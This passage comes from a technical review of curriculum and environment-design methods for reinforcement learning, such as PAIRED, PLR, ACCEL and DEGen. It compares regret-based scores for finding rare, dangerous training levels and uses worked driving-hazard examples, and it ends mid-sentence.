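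They tested three remedies. The first gives the generator and both agents an *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping their choices varied. The second, *behavioural cloning*, trains the protagonist partly to imitate the antagonist. The third replaces the trained generator with random edits to earlier levels, and favours levels with a large performance gap between the two agents. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, random edits helped less than the entropy bonus. With a budget of 25 blocks, PAIRED solved 24% of attempts across 12 test mazes. The entropy bonus raised this to 45%. Cloning alone reduced it to 18%, but cloning with the entropy bonus raised it to 59%, close to the 64% achieved by a method that replays high-regret random levels. In car racing, PAIRED beat that replay method when it used the entropy bonus and both agents imitated each other.

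Imitation makes hazards harder to find. The more alike the two agents become, the more likely they are to fail on the same icy bridge, and the generator then gets no reward for building it. Anyone who uses PAIRED for safety should check that the antagonist can handle known hazards. Training it longer or giving it demonstrations of safe driving could help.

In the most promising recent approach, the generator builds the level as the agent explores it. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) call this method DEGen in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. The generator fills in only what the agent is about to see and is rewarded along the way, so it can learn which of its choices mattered. DEGen has no antagonist and estimates regret from the agent's own play.

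Mead and colleagues tested DEGen on mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes of this kind, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key, so mazes that require the key are rare and difficult. DEGen outperformed every replay method on these mazes, and its lead grew as the training mazes became larger and random generation produced fewer useful ones. However, it took about four times as long to train. The mazes are rare, as road hazards are, but failure is less severe because an agent that doesn't find the key loses only the reward for reaching the goal.

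A generator can also stop producing a hazard too early. Once the protagonist can handle icy bridges, levels with them no longer produce regret, so the generator moves on and the protagonist may forget what it learned. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists such forgetting among PAIRED's weaknesses, along with the computation needed to train several agents and a tendency to choose levels that are still too hard to learn from. A variant called REPAIRED stores the generated levels and replays those with high regret.

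The best evidence that regret can pick out rare levels comes from methods that select or edit levels instead of training a generator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. With domain randomisation, the mouse learned to run to the corner instead of looking for the cheese, unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. With all the regret-based methods, 1% was enough, because they chose those mazes far more often than random sampling would.

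The benefit faded when such mazes were very rare, except for the most advanced method when it used the exact value of the best achievable return. In a harder task with keys and chests, the same method did worse than randomisation when it had to estimate that value. Regret can therefore help with rare levels if the method can find or build them and can determine how much better the agent could have done.

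### When one failure is far worse than another

Dennis and colleagues also prove that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, if three conditions hold. Every return must count as either a success or a failure. A single policy must be able to succeed on all of those levels. The range of returns among successes, and the range among failures, must each be smaller than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.

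Let C be the gap between the returns for success and failure. On a solvable level, the successful policy and the best policy for that level both succeed, so their returns differ by less than C. On any other level both fail, and their returns again differ by less than C. The successful policy's regret is therefore always below C. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it cannot be a minimax regret policy.

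Hazards easily break these conditions. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for missing it and −100 for crashing. Two failures can then differ by 100, while success earns only 1 more than missing the goal without a crash.

Suppose the agent approaches a bridge in fog. On one level the bridge is intact and leads to the goal. On another it has collapsed, and the goal is unreachable. The agent can't tell which level it is on until it is too late to stop.

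| Policy | Return, bridge intact | Return, bridge collapsed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 1 | −100 | 100 |
| Always stop | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Driving on succeeds wherever success is possible, but the minimax regret policy is to stop. If a crash earned only −0.5, the spread among failures would be smaller than the gap between failure and success. The largest regret from driving on would then be 0.5, and the minimax regret policy would be to drive.

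If the agent can also choose at random, the best policy drives on once in 101 approaches, which makes the regret 0.99 on both levels. A designer who finds that too often can restrict the agent to fixed choices or raise the penalty.

Safety can require an agent to miss the goal rather than risk a crash, particularly when nobody knows how often the bridge collapses. But the minimax regret agent would almost never cross a foggy bridge, even if the true chance of collapse were one in a million, so it may be useless as a driver. An agent that maximises its average return would cross whenever the chance of collapse was below 1 in 101.

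The conflict arises only because the fog hides the danger. If the agent could see the bridge, it could drive across when the bridge is intact and stop when it isn't, with no regret on either level. Adding a sensor, or letting the agent slow down and look, can often improve both safety and usefulness more than adjusting the penalty.

### Hidden and unavoidable dangers

Hidden dangers can also take training time from dangers the agent could learn to handle. Beukman, Coward and colleagues call this problem *regret stagnation* in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Suppose a road forks in fog with no room to stop, and one branch leads to the goal and the other to a crash. The agent can't do better than a coin toss, which returns −49.5 on average. An agent that knew the right branch would earn 1, so the regret is 50.5 and no training can reduce it. The icy bend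 in the first table has a regret of 50, and training may be able to remove nearly all of it. But a generator that maximises regret will keep building foggy forks, and the agent may never practise on the bend.

Beukman and colleagues propose ReMiDi, which first finds a minimax regret policy, then fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise on the highest-regret levels. It removes those levels from the generator's choices and repeats the process with the rest. In the example, the agent would keep tossing a coin at the fork and move on to practise on the icy bend. In tests with a lot of irreducible regret, ReMiDi did significantly better than standard regret-based training.

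A crash that no policy can avoid or soften has zero regret, however severe it is, because the best policy crashes just as badly. Regret-based training therefore doesn't prioritise it, which saves effort because there is nothing to learn, but the designer still has to deal with the danger by other means, such as keeping the car off that road. If braking could instead reduce the penalty for the crash from 100 to 30, an agent that didn't brake would have a regret of 70. PAIRED would then train on the level if the antagonist had learned to brake.

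Whether a crash is unavoidable also depends on where the level begins. If the car is already sliding toward the edge of a bridge, it may fall under every policy, in which case the regret is 0. If the level begins a kilometre earlier, the car can avoid the fall by slowing down or taking another road, and the same crash has a regret of 100 or more. Levels meant to teach an agent to avoid a hazard should therefore start while the agent can still avoid it.

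## Replaying levels with high scores

PLR replays levels from whatever program already produces them, so it doesn't need a trained generator. That program can be a black box, as long as it produces the same level whenever it gets the same seed.

### How PLR picks a level

At the start of each episode, PLR selects either a new level or one the agent has already seen. If the set of training levels is fixed, the chance of a replay equals the fraction of the set that the agent has seen, so replays become more common as new levels run out. If the supply of levels is unlimited, the designer sets the chance, for example at one half.

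The agent plays the chosen level with its current policy and trains on the result. PLR then gives the level a score based on the TD errors δ from that episode of T steps:

S = (1/T) Σ_t | δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + … |

The sum between the bars is the *generalised advantage estimate*. It measures how much better or worse the episode went from step t onward than the critic had predicted. The parameter λ, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.95, controls how much later errors count. Taking the absolute value keeps good and bad surprises from cancelling out.

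Suppose the critic predicts three steps perfectly and the fourth is a crash with a TD error of −10. With γλ = 0.95, the four sums are about −8.6, −9.0, −9.5 and −10, so the score is 9.3. The average size of the four TD errors is only 2.5. The score is higher because the crash's error is also included in the sums for the three steps before it.

But a crash raises the score less in a long episode. If the same crash ends a drive of 1,000 steps, the score is only 0.2. An uneventful drive of the same length, in which random noise gives the TD errors a standard deviation of 0.1, scores about 0.26 and so ranks higher. A designer who wants PLR to prioritise levels with crashes should use short levels built around the dangerous stretch of road.

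PLR sorts the levels by score and gives each one a probability based on its rank:

P_S(i) = (1/rank_i)^(1/b) / Σ_k (1/rank_k)^(1/b)

The setting b is called the *temperature*, and a lower temperature concentrates the draws on the top-ranked levels. (Jiang and colleagues write it as β, which has a different meaning in PER.)

A score describes the policy that last played the level, so it goes out of date as the agent learns. PLR therefore also uses a second distribution, based on *staleness*, the number of episodes since the agent last played the level. If c is the current episode and C_i is the one in which the agent last played level i, then

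P_C(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ_k (c − C_k)

The final probability mixes the two, with a setting ρ that controls the share given to staleness:

P = (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C

The table shows the result for four stored levels with ρ = 0.1.

| Level | Score | Episodes since last played | Chance of replay, b = 1 | Chance of replay, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 0.8 | 2 | 43.4% | 90.1% |
| Foggy junction | 0.5 | 8 | 22.4% | 0.9% |
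| Icy bend | 0.3 | 30 | 17.4% | 3.0% |
| Dry straight road | 0.1 | 60 | 16.8% | 6.0% |

At a temperature of 0.1, which Jiang and colleagues used in their main experiments, nearly all the score-based draws go to the roundabout, and almost all of the icy bend's 3% chance of replay comes from staleness. If its next replay ends in an unexpected crash that raises its score to 0.9, the icy bend ranks first and its chance of replay rises to about 90%. A score of 900 would have the same effect, because ranks don't reflect severity here, as in PER.

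Later methods mostly keep this loop. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses the same mixture of scores and staleness, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) and Yuan and colleagues use different scores.

### New episodes on old levels

PLR stores each level's seed, its score and when the agent last played it, but no transitions. Whereas PER reuses stored transitions, PLR has the agent play the level again with its current policy, which produces new data and updates the level's score. PLR therefore works with algorithms that train only on recent episodes, such as proximal policy optimisation, which all the experiments below used.

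Each replay requires simulating a full episode, and the simulator must be able to return to the same level. This is impossible on a real road, where nobody can recreate last winter's ice. A good simulation may also be hard to build. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) notes that a faithful driving simulator needs simulated drivers who already drive well, but producing a good driver was the purpose of the training.

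If a tyre bursts by chance once in 1,000 drives, the agent may replay the road hundreds of times without seeing a burst. The designer can have the seed determine the burst as well as the road, so that every replay includes it. The agent will then see far more bursts than it would in reality, and PLR has no importance weights to correct for this.

### Results on unseen levels

Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their levels from seeds. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen. On average, agents trained with PLR scored 28% higher than agents trained with uniform sampling. The leading method of the time, which altered the images the agent saw, did about as well, and the two methods together scored 76% higher than uniform sampling. PLR significantly improved scores in 10 of the 16 games. It raised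 the score from 3.7 to 10.9 in *BigFish* but made no difference in *Maze*. On a harder version of the benchmark with 500 training levels, PLR scored 35% higher than uniform sampling.

Both parts of the mixture were necessary. Using only scores or only staleness gave considerably worse results than uniform sampling.

The other tests used MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles. In one, the agent must find a key, which may be under a box, and use it to open a door, which may be blocked by a ball. According to Jiang's thesis, PLR raised the average return on new levels from 0.53 to 0.85 on the easier version of this puzzle and from 0.65 to 0.73 on a harder one. In a simpler task of walking through up to four rooms, the return hardly changed. PLR gradually moved from easy levels to hard ones without any information about their difficulty. On the harder key puzzle, an agent trained with PLR on 6,000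 levels did better than one that sampled uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion levels.

These results showed that TD errors can identify useful levels, but they provide little evidence about rare ones. If a hazard occurs in one level in 10,000, there is a 98% chance that a training set of 200 levels doesn't contain it. The tests also measured only average returns.

### Finding a rare level and keeping it

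When the supply of levels is unlimited, PLR keeps a fixed number of them in a buffer. For their mazes, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues used a buffer of 4,000 levels, replayed levels in half of all episodes, and set both the temperature and ρ to 0.3. Suppose again that one random level in 10,000 contains the hazard.

Under uniform sampling, the agent would meet the hazard once in 10,000 episodes on average. PLR plays new levels only half the time, so it needs 20,000 episodes on average to find the first level with the hazard. But if that level then has the highest score in the buffer, the agent replays it in about 30% of all episodes, or 3,000 times as often as it would meet the hazard under uniform sampling. PLR can therefore give the agent as much practice as it needs with a rare hazard after finding it only once.

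The advantage depends on the score. If the level ranks only 100th, the agent replays it almost solely because of staleness, about once in 27,000 episodes. The level could rank this low if the agent crashes every time and the critic has learned to expect it. Even then, staleness ensures that PLR, unlike PER, eventually replays any level that stays in the buffer and checks whether its score is still low.

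The difficulty is keeping the icy bend in the buffer. When the buffer is full and a new level arrives, PLR finds the stored level it is least likely to replay and replaces it if the new level has a higher score. Once the agent has learned to handle the icy bend, the bend has a low score, and just after a replay it also has low staleness, so PLR may soon discard it. If the agent later forgets how to drive on ice, it must wait for another icy bend to turn up by chance, which takes 20,000 episodes on average.

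A larger buffer delays the removal of hazard levels. On the easier key puzzle, Jiang and colleagues found that smaller buffers gave worse results, and with only 500 levels, PLR no longer beat uniform sampling. A more direct remedy is to exempt levels with known hazards from removal and replay them at a fixed minimum rate.

### Training only on selected levels

The original PLR has no guarantee about the agent's worst level. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues derived one by treating PLR as a game between the agent and two teachers: a *generator*, which produces levels at random, and a *curator*, which picks stored levels with high regret. In the original PLR, the agent trains on levels from both.

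Training on the generator's levels can move the agent away from the minimax regret policy. The table adds numbers to their example. There are two rare levels and many ordinary ones, and the agent must choose its policy without knowing which level it is on.

| Policy | Return on rare level A | Return on rare level B | Return on each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
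| Specialist for B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise favouring A | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Compromise favouring B | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Tossing a coin between the two specialists gives a regret of 0.5 on each rare level, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. But suppose half of the training comes from the curator, which alternates between the two rare levels, and half from the generator, which hardly ever produces them. The specialists then have an average return of 0.25 and the compromises 0.26, so the agent learns to toss a coin between the compromises. This raises its average return by only 0.01 but increases its regret on each rare level from 0.5 to 0.74.

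Jiang, Dennis and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. Let p be the share of training that comes from the curator, and let B⁺ and B⁻ be the highest and lowest possible returns. At a Nash equilibrium, the agent's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the agent's policy with the best policy for the curator's levels alone. The agent's policy does at least as well on the full mix of levels. Replacing the generator's share of the mix with the curator's levels can change either policy's average return by at most (1 − p) times the range of returns. In the worst case, the agent's policy loses that much and the other policy gains as much, so the other policy can end up ahead by at most twice that amount.

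| Share of training from the curator | Bound for returns from 0 to 1 | Bound for returns from −100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 20.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a share of 0.5, the bound is as large as the whole range of returns, so it guarantees nothing. At 0.9, if every drive either reaches the goal or fails, the agent may fail up to 20 percentage points more often than necessary on its worst level. This is true in both columns, but failures are much more severe in the second, where they are crashes rather than missed goals. To keep the excess regret below 1 when a crash lowers the return by 100, more than 99.5% of the training must come from the curator.

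*Robust PLR* trains the agent only on replayed levels. The agent still plays new random levels so that PLR can score them, but it doesn't update its policy on those episodes. Robust PLR also scores levels with an estimate of regret instead of the original score, which can favour policies with highly variable returns.

Although this discards half the training data, it improved the results. On eight test mazes, the average return was 0.5 with the original PLR, 0.6 with robust PLR, and 0.7 with robust PLR trained long enough to make as many updates as the original. In the car-racing simulator, agents trained on random tracks and then drove copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits. Their average return was 341 when they trained on all the random tracks, 408 with the original PLR and 534 with robust PLR. Robust PLR also tended to have the best minimum return over ten attempts at a circuit, which is closer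 to a safety measure than the average. However, the simulator has no penalty for driving off the map, so even the worst attempts were only slow or incomplete laps.

The guarantee has the same weakness as PAIRED's, since nobody has proved that training reaches the equilibrium. It also assumes that the curator can pick the highest-regret level out of all possible levels. In practice, the curator can pick only from levels the generator has produced, and Jiang, Dennis and colleagues stress that the method depends completely on the quality of those levels. If the generator has never produced an icy bridge, the agent's regret on icy bridges may be very large without affecting its training.

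### Better sources of levels

Mead and colleagues observe that replay methods have generally outperformed learned generators. REPAIRED and ACCEL both use replay and are designed to supply it with better levels.

REPAIRED, from the same paper as robust PLR, replaces the random generator with PAIRED's trained one. The protagonist and the antagonist each have their own buffer. When the generator builds a new level, both agents play it without learning, and the generator learns from the gap between their returns. In the other episodes, each agent trains on a level from its buffer. The generator is trained to produce high-regret levels and replay prioritises them, so at equilibrium the protagonist has a minimax regret policy.

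In experiments, adding replay to PAIRED, which gives REPAIRED, raised the average return from 0.2 to 0.4 on the test mazes and from 19 to 293 on the Formula 1 circuits. However, the trained generator showed no advantage over random levels. Robust PLR, using purely random levels, scored higher than REPAIRED on both the mazes and the circuits, and on the circuits even training on all the random tracks scored higher. REPAIRED's generator also learns slowly, because it is updated only in episodes with new levels.

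*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes ACCEL, which creates new levels by editing old ones. After the agent has trained on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding a wall or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning, and ACCEL adds the level to the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough. Training usually starts from very simple levels, such as empty rooms, and the edits build up over many generations.

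ACCEL relies on the assumption that similar levels have similar regret. Where this holds, editing can find hazards that random generation would almost never produce. The hazard described earlier, which requires six parameters each to take one particular value out of ten, occurs in one random level in a million. Suppose each correct value makes the level a little more dangerous and so raises its regret. If every edit changes one parameter at random and ACCEL builds on the levels with higher regret, it will take about 130 edits on average to correct a level with all six values wrong.

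When agents trained on small mazes were tested on mazes more than ten times larger in area, ACCEL's agent succeeded in 53% of attempts and robust PLR's in 25%, while all the other methods failed. ACCEL also trained a simulated two-legged walker to about 75% of the best possible performance on varied terrain, almost three times robust PLR's result. To check whether the edits were responsible, Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced them with an equal number of extra random levels, and the average success rate on the test mazes fell from 79% to 58%.

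In the walker environment, falling carries a penalty of 100, and many random terrains are too hard for a beginner. Parker-Holder and colleagues suspect that agents trained on such terrain become too cautious, avoiding falls by not trying to walk. ACCEL starts with easy terrain, which lets the agent learn to walk before falls become hard to avoid. When ACCEL started with difficult terrain instead, its average return was 141 rather than 203.

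ACCEL's closest test to a hazard is a 7 by 7 grid in which some squares contain lava. Touching lava ends the episode, and reaching the goal scores 1 minus a small deduction for each step. On grids with 20 lava tiles, ACCEL scored 0.35, robust PLR 0.25, random levels 0.23 and PAIRED 0.06. ACCEL's agent still failed on most of these grids, even though they came from the range of levels it could have trained on. The lava was also common, and touching it carried no penalty beyond missing the goal.

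Editing can also fill the buffer with variations on a few levels. In the lava grids, when ACCEL used a small buffer and no new random levels, a much larger share of its highest-regret levels descended from ten originals, and the agent did worse. Using a larger buffer and drawing 10% of levels from the random generator reduced this problem. In a road simulator, editing could similarly produce hundreds of icy bends and no icy bridges.

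Editing helps little when levels close to a hazard have no more regret than other levels. If the six parameters cause a crash only in one exact combination, and the agent drives perfectly well when five of them are right, regret stays at zero until the sixth is also right. ACCEL then does not favour the levels closest to the hazard. It can find the combination only by chance, and is likely to need about as many tries as random generation.

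## Estimating regret when failures are rare

Robust PLR and ACCEL choose levels by regret, but they can only estimate it because the best achievable return on a level is unknown. Most estimates at least reflect an agent's failures when they are frequent, but some are unaffected by a failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes.

### Three levels with known regret

Suppose there are three levels, each lasting a single step. On the first, the agent crosses a narrow bridge for a return of 1, but once in 1,000 times it steers the wrong way and falls, for a return of −100. On the second, a small maze, the agent chooses between two corridors. Half the time it picks the correct one and gets a return of 1, and otherwise it gets 0. On the third, the return is 1 or −1 depending on the toss of a fair coin, whatever the agent does.

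| Level | Agent's average return | Best achievable average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.899 | 1 | 0.101 |
| Maze | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even exact regret ranks the maze above the bridge, because it weights each failure by how often the agent makes it. The bridge ranks first only if the penalty for falling exceeds 499. A designer who wants regret-based training to favour rare disasters has to set large enough penalties for them and use a score that responds to those penalties.

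### Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues proposed the two most widely used estimates of regret when they developed robust PLR. *Positive value loss* (PVL) is the original PLR score, except that it counts negative sums as zero instead of taking their absolute value.

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, 0)

We can see why this might approximate regret by setting λ to 1. Each TD error adds the critic's estimate for the next state, and the following error subtracts it, so all the estimates cancel except the first. This leaves the return from step t onward minus V(s_t). When that return exceeds the critic's prediction, PVL uses it in place of the best achievable return, and uses the prediction in place of the agent's average return. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues call the estimate highly biased, because the current policy's return may be far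 below a better policy's.

With an accurate critic, PVL gives the coin the highest score of the three levels. Half the tosses beat the predicted 0 by 1, for an average of 0.5. In the maze, half the attempts beat 0.5 by 0.5, for an average of 0.25. On the bridge, nearly every crossing beats 0.899 by 0.101, for an average of 0.10.

*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) replaces the current episode's return with R_max, the highest return that the agent has ever had on the level:

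MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

This gives 1 − 0.899 = 0.101 for the bridge and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the maze, both equal to the true regret. The coin scores 1 because a single lucky toss sets the highest return.

The formula also gives wrong estimates when rewards arrive during an episode. Suppose a car has already earned 9 of a possible 10, and the critic correctly predicts 1 more. R_max minus the prediction is 9, although the agent has done nothing wrong. Mead and colleagues therefore restrict MaxMC to environments that give their reward at the end of an episode. In car racing, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues avoided the problem by using only the critic's estimate for the first state.

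### When the critic expects no crash

A critic rarely values the bridge at 0.899. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains only on recent episodes, so most batches contain no fall and the estimate drifts toward 1. When the estimate is 1, a safe crossing produces a TD error of 0 and a fall produces −101.

PVL counts the −101 as 0, and MaxMC is 1 − 1 = 0. The level therefore gets the same score as one the agent has mastered, even though the agent has just fallen off the bridge. The original PLR score would be 101, so replacing it with either estimate of regret removes the evidence of the failure from the level's score.

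Both estimates can recover if the agent trains on the fall. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic's estimate drops from 1 to −9.1, and the next safe crossing scores 10.1 on either measure. But a level with a score of 0 may not be replayed for a long time, and by then other training may have moved the estimate back toward 1. The problem is worse in robust PLR if the fall happens the first time the agent tries the level. The agent doesn't learn from that episode, and with a score of 0 the bridge won't enter a full buffer, so the program discards it right after the fall.

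### Learnability

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether PVL and MaxMC find levels that are useful for training. Their measure of usefulness, which they took from earlier work, is *learnability*. If the agent succeeds on a level with probability p, its learnability is

p(1 − p)

In the product p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement. The product is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5.

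Learnability can also be derived from the policy gradient. Suppose a single parameter θ, the log-odds of the right action, determines the policy. The chance of success is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and its slope is dp/dθ = p(1 − p). Learnability is therefore the rate at which the chance of success rises with θ.

Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly over the range of success rates. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with the success rate. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but its scores varied so much that it often favoured levels the agent had already solved. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the critic, which has to predict returns from a robot's limited range readings. The levels stored during training showed the same pattern:

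| Levels | Average learnability | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 0.01 | 85% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% |
| Levels chosen by learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

By this measure, the levels that PLR and ACCEL stored were hardly more useful than random ones. A high success rate would be acceptable if the remaining failures were severe, since rare failures occur on levels where the agent usually succeeds. But neither PVL nor MaxMC selects for severe failures, and both score them zero when the critic is over-optimistic.

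As a remedy, Rutherford and colleagues propose *Sampling for Learnability* (SFL), which measures p directly. In the robot task, the agent plays 5,000 random levels after every 50 updates, then trains on the 100 with the highest learnability. The extra play takes little time on a graphics processor because the program can run thousands of levels at once and doesn't update the policy. SFL outperformed PLR and ACCEL in robot navigation and in grid mazes, most clearly on the levels that each agent handled worst.

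An idealised method that selected solvable levels by their true failure rate, 1 − p, performed about as well as SFL in the single-robot task. This suggests that the problem is the estimates of regret, not regret itself. Selecting by true failure rate performed poorly when the random levels included unsolvable ones, which have a failure rate of 1.

Learnability has a serious flaw for rare hazards because it ignores how bad a failure is. The bridge scores 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001, compared with 0.25 for the maze, and it would still score 0.001 if the penalty for falling were a million. The experiments couldn't reveal this because the robot task gives a reward of −4 for a collision and +4 for reaching the goal, so no failure is much worse than a success is good.

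Multiplying learnability by the gap between the returns for success and failure makes the score reflect severity again. The bridge then scores 0.001 × 101 = 0.10 and the maze still scores 0.25. For rare failures, this product is nearly equal to regret, which is (1 − p) times the same gap. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns to generalise learnability to levels with more than two outcomes. The variance uses the square of the gap, so the bridge scores 10.2, the coin 1 and the maze 0.25. Both variants can only be estimated properly if the agent sees the failure. If it plays the bridge ten times, there is a 99% chance that it never falls, in which case learnability and both variants are estimated as zero.

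The score also depends on what the designer counts as success. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, which uses learnability to select levels written by a language model, gives the agent a large bonus for completing each level's goal. Without the bonus, the agent pursued easier rewards, and the program couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels where the agent wasn't pursuing the goal. In a driving simulator, "success" might mean reaching the destination, reaching it without a collision, or only avoiding a collision, and the same hazard may have very different learnability under each definition.

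### Maximised negative advantage

Mead and colleagues object that PVL scores levels using the wrong prediction errors. The agent usually does worse on a difficult level than the critic predicts, and PVL discards those errors. They propose a score that keeps them, called *maximised negative advantage* (MNA).

The derivation assumes an environment without chance. If the agent has reached some state, it could repeat the same actions and reach it again. The best policy must therefore earn at least as much as the agent would by going to the most promising state on its path and continuing as usual from there. With an accurate critic, this gives a lower bound on regret:

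regret ≥ max[V(s_0), r_0 + γV(s_1), r_0 + γr_1 + γ²V(s_2), …] − V(s_0)

Suppose the critic values the start of a drive at 0.5 and a later junction at 0.9, and the car then skids and ends with a return of 0. The best policy can get a return of at least 0.9, so the regret is at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

A learned critic may overrate a state somewhere along the path, and the more states the maximum covers, the more likely this is. Mead and colleagues therefore look only n steps ahead. They also replace V(s_0) with the rewards of those n steps plus the critic's estimate for the state that follows:

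G_t^(n) = max[V(s_t), …, r_t + … + γⁿV(s_{t+n})] − [r_t + … + γⁿV(s_{t+n})]

This measures how far the agent fell from the best position it passed through. In the example, it fell from 0.9 to 0. The full score combines the values for different n with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ, averages the result over the steps of the episode, and is zero if the agent has never solved the level.

For a single step, G_t^(1) is −δ when the TD error is negative and 0 otherwise. If the critic predicts 1, a fall from the bridge scores 101. The full formula gives about 96 with λ = 0.95, because the term for n = 0 is always zero. Over many crossings, the one-step score averages 0.001 × 101 = 0.101, which equals the true regret.

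When the critic is accurate, positive and negative errors balance, so one-step negative advantage equals PVL on average. It gives the coin 0.5 because the coin breaks the assumption that the agent can repeat a good result. It improves on PVL when the critic is over-optimistic, as critics tend to be when failures are rare.

PLR keeps only the score from the latest episode, so a fall moves the bridge to the top of the ranking, and the next safe crossing returns its score to zero. A slowly changing average would preserve the effect of the fall for longer. If each new score has a weight of 0.01, a fall raises the bridge's average from 0 to about 1, and the average then stays above the maze's 0.25 for about 140 safe crossings.

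### Mazes with a locked door

Mead and colleagues compared the scores in the locked-door mazes described earlier. They trained agents on random 13 by 13 mazes, few of which require the key, and tested them on hand-designed mazes that all require it. The table shows how often the agents solved the test mazes.

| Score | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|
| PVL | 3% | 45% |
| MaxMC | 29% | 72% |
| MNA | 84% | 90% |

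Agents trained on all the random mazes solved 52%, so PLR with either of the older scores did worse than no selection. Agents trained with SFL solved 68%. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability does less well here because it uses only the final outcome of an episode, not the path. Agents trained with DEGen, their generator that builds levels during play, solved 93% when the generator was trained to maximise MNA. Training it to maximise PVL or MaxMC instead worked no better than using random levels. PAIRED also did extremely poorly, since its second agent hadn't learned to use the key either.

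Replay fell behind DEGen in larger mazes, even with MNA. With 17 by 17 training mazes, PLR with MNA solved 77%, ACCEL 57% and DEGen 78%. With 21 by 21 mazes, they solved 43%, 31% and 80%. Agents in both larger sizes trained for half as many updates as those in the 13 by 13 mazes, which may explain part of the drop from 13 by 13 to 17 by 17, but the training settings were the same for 17 by 17 and 21 by 21.

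MNA did not do best in every environment. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, ACCEL solved 51% of test levels with MaxMC and 21% with MNA, while PLR solved 36% with either. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and many of the rest are probably hard. Mead and colleagues think preferring easier levels may help in such an environment.

Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, found a similar benefit from such regret estimates. They paired random instructions with random grid levels, and only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, since an instruction might be to open a door that the level didn't have. Random training solved almost none of the test problems. Robust PLR and ACCEL did far better because their buffers gradually filled with solvable pairs. When the researchers changed the sampling so that 83.4% of pairs were solvable, random training did as well as the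 other methods.

The right score for a hazard therefore depends on the levels around it. MNA is the better choice if most levels are easy and a few are dangerous, as on ordinary roads. If the generator mostly produces impassable roads, the older scores' preference for solvable levels may outweigh their other faults.

### Parameter change and transition prediction

Two other scores try to avoid depending so heavily on the critic's TD errors. PACE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, measures how much a level changes the policy. After an episode, the program makes a trial update, records the difference between the new and old parameters, and discards the update. The score is

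S = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α

where α is the step size. The derivation takes two steps. For a small update, the improvement in return is approximately the gradient multiplied by the change in parameters. If the update follows the gradient, the change is α times the gradient, so the gradient is the change divided by α. Substituting this gives the formula.

For the one-parameter policy, the gradient of the average return is p(1 − p) times the gap between the two returns. This gradient is 0.10 for the bridge, 0.25 for the maze and 0 for the coin. With a step size of 1, the PACE scores are the squares of these gradients, which are 0.010, 0.063 and 0. PACE would then be the only score apart from exact regret to give the coin a score of zero.

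But an update from one episode also contains luck, and squaring prevents lucky and unlucky changes from cancelling. Each toss moves the parameter by 0.5 in one direction or the other, so the coin always scores 0.25, four times the maze's score. The bridge scores almost 0 after a safe crossing and about 10,000 after a fall, or 10.2 on average. In practice the fall would score much less, because PPO limits how far one update can move the policy. Yuan and colleagues say their derivation relies on idealised assumptions and is meant only as motivation.

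On hand-designed mazes, PACE had an interquartile mean success rate of 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for the best of PLR, robust PLR, ACCEL and random levels. In Craftax, a survival game with many dangers, the corresponding scores were 0.694 and 0.618, and their confidence intervals overlapped widely. The comparison didn't include SFL or MNA. An interquartile mean also leaves out the worst quarter of results, where the effects of a rare disaster would probably appear.

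Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, keep PVL but add a measure of how badly the agent understands what its actions do. They split the regret of an action into the critic's error, the reward lost immediately, and the value lost in the states that follow. PVL mainly reflects the critic's error. The value lost later also depends on how well the agent can predict the next state, so they train a separate network to predict it and set

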